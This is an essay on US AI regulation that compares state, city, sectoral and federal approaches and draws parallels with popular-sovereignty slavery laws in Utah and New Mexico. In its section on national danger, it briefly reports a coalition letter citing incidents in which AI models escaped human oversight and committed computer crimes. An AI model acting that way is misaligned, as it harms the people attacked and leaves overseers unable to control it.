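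Sanders and Schneier replied to the complaint that fifty sets of rules are unworkable by saying that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation. These are poor examples, because federal agencies set the main safety standards for cars and toys and approve new drugs for the whole country, and states have little room to set different standards. They gave a better example in the large AI companies, which already comply with European Union rules that are much stricter than any state's, though a small company may find compliance harder.

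### What states and cities have enacted

The main state and city laws range from duties on a few large developers to a ban on one kind of software in shops. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
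| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of software that influences major decisions about people | Notice, an explanation after a refusal, correction of wrong data | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with state enforcement on hold |
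| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Chatbot operators | Tell users they are talking to AI, estimate their age, protect minors, respond to signs of suicide risk | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Providers of "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images | A ban, with penalties of $500,000 per violation | In force since August 1, 2026, with an appeal pending |
| Portland, Oregon, City Code 34.10 | Private businesses open to the public | No facial recognition, with some exceptions | In force since January 2021 |
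| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | A yearly bias audit of hiring software, a published summary, notice to candidates | In force since July 2023 |

The first three laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They mostly regulate how a developer manages risk, so they are only partly deployment rules. The news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

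These laws show that states copy each other, but not yet that they choose rules that have worked elsewhere. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, which had not yet taken effect and so had no results for New York to learn from.

Portland's law is the best example of a rule suited to local control. It bars private businesses from using facial recognition in places such as shops and restaurants. Hung notes exceptions for complying with other laws, unlocking personal devices and some online uses. A camera in a Portland shop scans the people who walk into that shop, so most of the good and bad effects stay in the city. Lincoln would probably have considered the law a local matter, like Indiana's cranberry laws.

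Minnesota's ban covers a product that people can use from anywhere. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The decision therefore gives little guidance on whether a state may ban such software.

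### Colorado's law and the suit against it

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it covered all "high risk" AI systems and created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when software puts people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or sex. The law was to take effect on June 30, 2026.

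xAI sued to stop it, and on April 24, 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It made companies prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The official defending the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser, had doubts of his own about it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

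Three days later the court approved a pause that the parties had jointly requested. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. It bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

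The legislature then passed a bill quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado governor signed bill concerning the use of automated decision making technology* dates the bill's introduction to May 1, its passage to May 12 and the governor's signature to May 14. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also signed the letter urging Congress to leave the states alone. In *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he told CBS News that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he might have been a little ahead of his time.

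The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's job, loan, housing, education, healthcare, insurance or public benefits. The organization using the software must give notice. If the decision goes against the person, the organization must also explain the software's role and let the person correct factual errors in the data. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC objected that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

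The rules were still in draft at the end of October 2026. If the order stands, the law will take effect on January 1, but the state will be unable to enforce it. Colorado's legislature acted faster than Congress, yet two and a half years after the first law passed, no company has had to comply with either version.

As an experiment, the 2024 law produced no data, so nobody knows whether its duty of prevention would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. Crenshaw complained that the state had not published a cost estimate for the new rules either. Other legislatures can still learn from Colorado how hard such a law is to defend against industry and the federal government.

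A better test may begin on January 1, when California's rules on automated decisions take effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules, which both cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. California regulates only businesses with yearly revenue above about $28 million, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Its rules also apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. But covered businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

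Colorado's rules cover organizations of any size, including nonprofits, and software that only assists a human, but they rely more on notices and explanations. Researchers could compare how often people in each state challenge a decision and succeed. The comparison will be harder if national lenders and employers follow the same procedure in both states.

### What New York City's hiring law has taught

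New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, has been in force long enough for researchers to study it. It covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

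The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides each racial or sex group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool selects, by the rate for the group with the highest one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio can still meet Local Law 144 if it publishes the number, though other discrimination laws still apply.

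Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices about the software from 13.

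Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers had overwritten an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it.

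Outsiders cannot tell why an employer has published no audit, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software. The employer may use no such software, may have concluded that the law does not cover what it uses, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published results hard to trust, because an employer with bad results had a good reason to decide that the law did not apply to it. This may partly explain why 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8.

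Missing data adds to the problem. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often make a tool fail the four-fifths rule.

City officials did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. State auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints.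 The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The experiment did offer lessons in how to write an audit law. Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations, and their findings point to a central register, a standard format and the preservation of old audits. Cen and Alur (2024) noted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city never specified whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The auditing firm Eticas built software to automate compliance and described its difficulties for other cities and states in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). Eticas sells audits and so gains if more places require them, but it reported similar problems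 with missing groups and unreliable data.

None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer. Measuring that would require knowing which employers use the tools and whom they hired before and after the law, and the law does not require employers to publish either. For now, the city's experience supports the claim that one jurisdiction's mistakes can help others draft better rules much more than the claim that local governments know best how to control AI in their own area. New York is the largest city in the country, and few others have more staff to enforce such a law.

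The city has also had trouble tracking its own software. Another local law requires its agencies to list their algorithmic tools each year. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a further audit by the comptroller, which examined the city's reliance on agencies to report those tools themselves. A year earlier, the comptroller had found that New York State had no effective system for governing its agencies' AI either.

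### The separate case for sectoral regulators

Governments can also divide AI regulation by field. The United Kingdom chose this approach in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no statutory force, and the government decided against creating a new AI regulator or a general AI law.

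The white paper's main argument was that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop needs different rules from a similar one that helps doctors diagnose patients. The medicines regulator already judges whether medical software is safe, and the financial regulator already supervises how banks treat customers, so each can regulate AI in a field it understands. Parliament has sometimes legislated for a single field. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, not the person in the driver's seat, will be responsible for how an authorized self-driving car drives.

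The UK's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, said it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025, so existing regulators were still applying mostly existing law.

This approach works less well where no regulator is clearly in charge. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy had no regulator responsible for applying the principles, including recruitment, which New York City chose to regulate. Fields can also overlap, as when a general-purpose chatbot gives medical and financial advice in the same conversation.

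Expertise in a field and authority over a place are different qualifications. A medicines regulator employs people who can read a clinical trial, and their judgment is as good for Leeds as for London, so they would have no reason to approve a diagnostic tool in one city and reject it in the other because voters disagreed. City councillors may know nothing about diagnostic software, but residents elected them and can remove them. They are better placed to decide how much surveillance residents will accept in local shops, which is partly a matter of preference that experts can't settle.

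Evidence for sectoral regulation is therefore not evidence for state or local regulation, or the reverse. British regulators could handle medical AI well without that showing that Colorado should write its own rules for it. Popular sovereignty is a precedent only for authority over a place. Cass and Douglas defended the settlers' right to govern themselves, and neither claimed that living in a territory gave settlers expertise on slavery.

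## The case for one national AI rule

People who call for a single national AI rule have one of two aims, which are often confused in the debate. Some want Congress to impose binding safeguards, because an accident with a very capable model could hurt people anywhere in the country. Others want Congress to remove state rules, because many different sets of rules burden companies that sell nationwide. Some in the second group would replace the state rules with a federal standard, while others would accept having no standard.

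Lincoln wanted Congress to exclude slavery from the territories because it affected the whole nation, while Calhoun had wanted to stop both Congress and the settlers from excluding it before statehood. A federal law that blocked state AI rules and added none would parallel Calhoun's plan. Lincoln's and Calhoun's positions were opposed, but one AI bill can combine federal safeguards with a block on state rules, since a member of Congress who wants the safeguards may give up state rules to get them.

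### The burden on a national market

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street, argue that AI is too interconnected for each state to regulate separately. In an article R Street published in early 2026, they warned of an "Algorithmic Articles of Confederation", a reference to the weak national government that the Constitution replaced. They reported that legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and passed more than 180.

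Frazier and Thierer's case is partly constitutional. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has not acted. In 1981 the Supreme Court used this doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, to strike down an Iowa law that kept 65-foot trucks off the state's roads. Frazier and Thierer think Iowa was wrong to regulate each truck as a separate object when it was part of a national network.

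A more recent case is harder for Frazier and Thierer to answer. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in too little space, although most of the pork came from other states. They reply that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for everyone else, but a developer cannot do this with an AI model. Training costs too much to repeat for each state, and a small change in training can alter the model's answers for users everywhere.

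Frazier developed this point in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay for a Yale regulation blog. He called training two frontier models, one for the San Francisco Bay Area and one for everyone else, "a billion dollar undertaking" and said no developer could afford fifty training runs. A developer would therefore build one model to suit the most demanding state, and people elsewhere would live under rules made by legislators they could not vote out. Lincoln similarly complained that a few settlers in Nebraska could reduce the weight of his vote in Illinois.

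The argument works well against a state law that forces a developer to change the model itself. Colorado's 2024 law came closest, because a developer might have had to retrain a model to prevent discriminatory results. But most of the main state laws require documents, reports, audits or notices. A developer can publish the same safety framework for California and New York, and no one has to retrain a chatbot for a clinic to tell patients they are talking to one. The pork case also weakens the constitutional claim, since the Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it changed how people did business elsewhere.

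In the essay, Frazier proposed that Congress regulate the development of frontier models and that states regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example by requiring disclosure or policing deceptive practices. In their article, he and Thierer went further and asked Congress to limit state-mandated audits and risk assessments. That would leave states to rely mainly on existing civil rights and consumer protection laws, which they usually enforce after someone has suffered harm.

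Frazier and Thierer wanted federal rules to replace state ones. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, boasted that the RAISE Act set the "national standard", they answered that New York should not set one for developers in other states. They proposed that Congress let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, set similar guidelines for the whole country.

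However, Frazier also argued that states may not step in on a national problem just because Congress has failed to act. He cited the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and said that only the national government had the authority to regulate frontier models. If he is right about both the danger and the Constitution, no one may regulate that danger until Congress acts. State legislators regard that gap as the main reason to keep their own laws.

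### What many sets of rules cost

The market argument depends on what companies spend to comply with state AI laws, but Frazier and Thierer's article gives no figure for this. They say the burden would fall hardest on small companies without legal staff. Frazier's billion-dollar figure is the cost of training two frontier models, but none of the main state laws requires a developer to train a second one.

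A useful estimate would separate the added cost of complying with multiple rules from the cost of complying with any rule at all. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a safety framework for California and another $50,000 adapting it for New York. If Congress replaced both laws with a similar national one, the developer would still need a framework and would save only about $50,000. The saving would be larger where states have different requirements, as Colorado and California will for large lenders starting in January.

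New York's RAISE Act covers only developers with very large revenues, so it is unlikely to drive a start-up out of business. The worry that state rules will hurt small firms is more reasonable in Colorado, whose rules on automated decisions have no size threshold.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in *AI Federalism* (2025), called the concern that state laws harm innovation legitimate but speculative, because the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on companies that develop or use AI. He expected most state proposals to fail and most of those that passed to impose little on developers. Only about 15% of the 2025 proposals passed, by Frazier and Thierer's own count.

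Bullock wrote in November 2025, before California's law on frontier developers took effect, so his judgment does not cover that law's costs. He also conceded that early rules can lock an industry into a bad path. That risk is a reason for Congress to act before anyone can measure the damage, but a bad federal rule carries the same risk and would cover every state at once.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

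Congress first tried to displace state AI laws without writing a standard of its own. In May 2025 the House passed the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill. Bullock describes how its supporters tried to save it in the Senate by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting laws that did not single out AI, and making it a condition of new federal broadband money. The Senate still removed it almost unanimously.

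Bullock objected mainly that the moratorium would have eliminated most state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". He asked readers to imagine a similar ban in the early years of electricity. Under that ban, the federal government would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines, or leave the work undone.

Removing rules without replacing them can still be good policy. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut federal control of air fares and routes and barred states from regulating them instead. But it covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services", a field that governments had regulated for decades. States kept their laws on lost luggage and zoning around airports. The AI moratorium would have applied to nearly every use of a technology that legislators were only beginning to understand.

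Republicans tried again that autumn. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language they hoped to add to the annual defense bill. President Trump called the same month for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state systems, as Andy Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. But outside the special budget process, supporters needed about seven Democratic votes in the Senate and did not get them. Congress passed the defense bill in December without the preemption. The bill did include limited rules on how military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

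Trump then turned to executive power. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, since federal law displaces state law only through the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. The executive order of December 11, 2025 therefore told federal agencies to use the powers they already had:

- The attorney general was to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
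- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from those states.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to examine whether their own authority could override some state rules.
- White House advisers were to draft a national framework for Congress to pass.

In an earlier draft, the White House criticized Colorado's 2024 law and California's law on frontier developers by name, according to *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The draft also listed interference with interstate commerce as one ground for suing, which is Frazier and Thierer's argument.

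The Justice Department formed the task force in January 2026 and joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April. The department argued on equal protection grounds, so the case did not test the claim about interstate commerce. Colorado rewrote its law within weeks, without any court ruling that it was invalid. Federal pressure may have contributed, though state officials already had doubts about the law.

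The White House published its framework for legislation on March 20, 2026. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* contrasts the administration's approach with a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Although the bill's long title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", it would override state AI laws only where they conflict with its own provisions, and it would let states adopt stronger protections.

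### The Great American AI Act

The next proposal was an open trade of one position for the other. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, and he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, she wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had moved her to act. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

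The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, though its standards would have been voluntary.

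In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The same limit would have applied to local governments, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, so Colorado could still have required lenders to explain automated loan refusals, and Portland could still have barred shops from using facial recognition.

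The boundary between development and deployment rules was less clear for the most capable models. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office said that the draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a word that the draft did not use for anything distinct from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption could reach all three. Those laws regulate deployment as well as development because they set some conditions for releasing a model, so a ban on state development rules can remove some deployment rules too.

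Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". Trahan's office could fairly reply that a national law would protect people in states with no frontier law. But the draft would have barred Illinois from strengthening its audits for three years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft did better than the moratorium on that test but still failed it, in his view.

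State lawmakers also feared losing their powers again, as Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported. Some conservatives objected too, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It kept the draft's Commerce Department provisions and narrowed the preemption, according to a release from Trahan's office reprinted in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. It also required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and help enforce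 the penalties, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But they would have enforced a federal rule and could not have written a stricter one in the areas the bill preempted.

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

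### The argument from national danger

By then, groups worried about catastrophic accidents wanted something different from the June trade. On September 16, 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026). The signers cited whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards, with independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further, and warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

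The letter did not count the incidents or estimate how likely a worse one was, but the case for national action does not depend on a precise estimate. A model that breaks into computers can reach a hospital in Ohio as easily as a hospital in California, and Ohio's voters have no say over California's rules. Congress can also authorize halting a model across the country, which a governor has no power to do, and it can draw on federal agencies, which know far more than state agencies about biological weapons and foreign hackers.

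None of this is a reason to stop a state from requiring more. If Illinois demands an extra audit from a developer, people in other states are no less safe. They might pay slightly more for the product or wait longer for it, but that objection belongs to the market argument. The danger argument supports a national floor, and supporters of a uniform rule still have to show that the burdens of extra state requirements outweigh the benefits.

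Three proposals in Congress now follow the danger argument. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They compare the three as they stood on December 4:

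| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
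| Power over release | The government can block a dangerous model | A developer needs approval before release | The commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |

Trahan's revised bill is the mildest. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the main demand in the coalition's letter. Obernolte has not signed on to this version, which drops the preemption he originally sought. Trahan says the two are still talking.

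Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think its licensing system would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does. In June the administration described its reviews of new frontier models as voluntary. A statute would make the process stricter and also clearer for developers. Commenting on the June draft, LawAI objected that the executive branch was relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company concerned.

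The SAFE AI draft gives the government the most power. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them even before a company used them internally. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

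The bill's sponsors say it would leave states free to do more. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

All three proposals concentrate on frontier models, so passing any of them would still leave most rules about hiring software, shop cameras and chatbots for children to someone else. They would also take time. The commerce secretary could use the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again. New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier developers take effect that week.

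## What local choice produced in Utah, New Mexico and Kansas

Both sides of the AI debate rely mostly on predictions, because few of the laws in dispute have been in force for long. Popular sovereignty has a longer record. Between 1850 and 1861, the legislatures of Utah, New Mexico and Kansas each used it to pass laws on slavery. Utah and New Mexico did so without bloodshed, while Kansas ended up with two rival governments and a guerrilla war. In all three places, outsiders strongly influenced the choice that Cass and Douglas wanted to leave to the settlers.

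### Utah's law on "service"

Mormon settlers reached the Salt Lake Valley in 1847, and a few southern converts brought enslaved people with them. Christopher Rich estimates in *The True Policy for Utah* that no more than 87 people were enslaved there in 1850, under 1% of the population, and fewer than 30 in 1860.

At first Utah's settlers passed no law on slavery. They badly wanted statehood, which would let them elect their own governor instead of accepting one from Washington. Thomas Kane, a well-connected friend in Philadelphia, warned them that any law on slavery would offend either the North or the South and damage their chances. Their lobbyist, John Bernhisel, hid the existence of slavery in Utah from members of Congress during the debates of 1850, according to Nathaniel Ricks's *A Peculiar Place for the Peculiar Institution* (2007). Ricks thinks Congress might otherwise have refused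 to let Utah decide. Bernhisel used local knowledge, which is often cited as a reason for local choice, to mislead Congress.

The territorial legislature took up slavery in January 1852. Brigham Young, the governor and head of the church, told it that nobody in Utah should own another person. But he also believed that God had cursed Black people to be servants, and he wanted a law to regulate their service. Orson Pratt, a legislator and senior church leader, opposed such a law. The University of Utah, which has published transcripts of the speeches, quotes him as asking, "Shall we hedge up the way before us by introducing this abominable slavery?" A recorder had taken the speeches down in shorthand but never wrote most of them out, so historians could not read those until an expert transcribed them in 2013.

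Pratt lost, and Young signed An Act in Relation to Service on February 4, 1852. It let slaveholders who moved to Utah claim the labor of the people they brought with them, in some cases for life. It also set conditions:

- The servant had to have come to Utah "of their own free will and choice".
- A master could not transfer a servant to someone else, or take the servant out of Utah, without the servant's consent.
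- A judge could cancel the arrangement if the master was cruel or failed to provide food, clothing or shelter.
- Masters had to send servants between six and twenty years old to school for at least eighteen months.

Historians disagree about whether the Utah act legalized slavery. Ricks wrote in 2007 that it did. Rich, who trained as a lawyer, argues that it did not, because a master owned a servant's labor but not the servant, and because children born in Utah did not inherit a lifetime of service. He compares the act to earlier laws in Indiana and Illinois, which let slaveholders turn slaves into servants under contracts that could last forty years. An early draft of the Utah act would have bound the servants' descendants until God lifted the supposed curse, but the legislature removed those words.

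In *Responses* (2012), Ricks reviewed Rich's article and accepted that the legislature had drawn on northern models, but thought almost anyone could find what they wanted in the text. He pointed out that people who had lived under the act later described their condition as slavery. Rich answered in his own *Responses* essay (2012) that a law's wording must take precedence over what people later thought it meant. He has since repeated the argument in a book with the historians W. Paul Reeve and LaJean Purcell Carruth. In a passage reprinted in the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Reeve, et al. state that Utah's servitude law was not a slave code*, they say that others have "incorrectly labeled" the act a slave code. The online archive BlackPast's *(1852) The Utah Territory Slave Code* still uses that label. The University of Utah's online exhibit *An Act in Relation to Service* calls the terms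 ambiguous "either by design or by accident" and notes that the legislators themselves disagreed about what they had created.

Rich is probably right about the status of children, but for adults the difference from slavery was small. Less than a month after Young signed the act, two church members sold a woman named Lucinda for $400. When another slaveholder died, his estate listed a man named Jerry at $700, a 16-year-old girl at $500 and an 11-year-old girl at $300. A person whose only alternative was to stay in slavery in Tennessee could not freely consent to serve for life in Utah. Rich concedes this and calls the system "involuntary servitude", so he and Ricks disagree more about the system's legal name than about how people lived under it.

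In the only known court case under the act, a Mormon bishop accused Williams Camp in 1856 of kidnapping a Black man named Dan to take him out of Utah without his consent. The judge let Dan testify against Camp, which courts in the South would not have allowed. But the court acquitted Camp, apparently because Dan was a runaway who owed him labor. Camp later sold Dan to a merchant, who resold him in 1859 for $800.

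Utah's leaders kept the issue out of national politics. They did not print the act in the territory's only newspaper, and few people elsewhere noticed it. A convention that met in 1856 to apply for statehood voted 26 to 5 against applying as a slave state. Utah remained a territory for another forty years anyway, largely because Mormons practiced polygamy.

The debate over the act can also obscure a larger group, coerced Native American laborers, whom few people in Washington were arguing about. Four days before passing the act, the legislature had let settlers buy Native American children from their captors and keep them as apprentices for up to twenty years. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘The other slavery’ a part of Utah history* counts hundreds of coerced Native American laborers in Utah, most of them children.

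### New Mexico's slave code

New Mexico's legislature had even less local reason to pass a law on Black slavery. Just over 90,000 people lived in the territory in 1860. *A Law that Would Make Caligula Blush?* (Stegmaier, 2012) reports contemporary estimates of between fewer than ten and fifty Black slaves there. Most were house servants whom army officers and federal officials had brought from the South. Landowners relied on peons, who worked to pay off debts and cost less than slaves. New Mexicans also held several hundred Native Americans in slavery, though no law authorized this.

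New Mexico's legislature passed a slave code in 1859 largely because Miguel Otero, its delegate in Congress, wanted one. Otero had no vote in the House, and the territory depended on the federal government for soldiers and money. In 1858, after southern congressmen had failed to bring Kansas into the Union as a slave state, they let Otero know that they would support bills to help New Mexico if its legislature recognized property in slaves. A slave code would also refute hints from a rival faction in New Mexico that Otero's friends sympathized with abolitionists.

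Writing home, Otero told the territory's US marshal that whether slavery would work in New Mexico "is not the question now", because the law's aim was to attract political attention. He asked Alexander Jackson, the territorial secretary and a recent arrival from Mississippi, to send copies of the law to newspapers in the slave states as soon as it passed.

Jackson probably wrote the bill. A legislator introduced it on January 22, 1859, and the governor, a slaveholder from North Carolina, signed it on February 3. The Hispanic members of the committee that reviewed it insisted on a statement that it would not apply to peons. Hardly anyone outside the government in Santa Fe knew about the bill. One opponent complained that the subject was "never discussed, nor even mooted before the people".

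The code prohibited owners from freeing slaves within the territory. A justice of the peace could order up to 39 lashes for a slave who spoke insolently to a white person or went out at night without a pass. The code also made it a crime to treat a slave cruelly or to hold a free Black person in slavery, but no Black person, including the victim, could testify against a white person.

Few slaveholders moved to New Mexico after the code passed, so Henry Clay was right when he predicted in 1850 that slavery was unlikely to spread there. But owners of the few people already enslaved in the territory could no longer free them there.

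The legislature nearly repealed the code within a year. In January 1860 Levi Keithly, the speaker of its lower house, introduced a repeal bill, and the members voted 12 to 9 against rejecting it immediately. That evening Oliver Hovey, who took credit for the code, invited members to his home. Samuel Watrous, a farmer who had asked Keithly to introduce the bill, wrote that Hovey's side handed out liquor and bribes in gold coin. Watrous was not neutral, but the next day seven members who had sided with Keithly helped remove him as speaker, by 11 votes to 5.

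A committee of five then recommended against repeal, in a report defending slaveholders' rights under the US Constitution. Two of the five told a newspaper correspondent that they knew nothing about slavery or the report. Stegmaier thinks a southern official, most likely Jackson, wrote the report for the committee.

John Bingham, an Ohio Republican, asked Congress to use its power under the 1850 act to cancel the slave code and a law that kept courts from hearing most complaints about masters who beat their peons. The House passed the bill 97 to 90 in May 1860, but a Senate committee under a proslavery chairman opposed it, and it died. The power to cancel territorial laws did not limit local choice here because the House and Senate were still divided over slavery, as in 1850.

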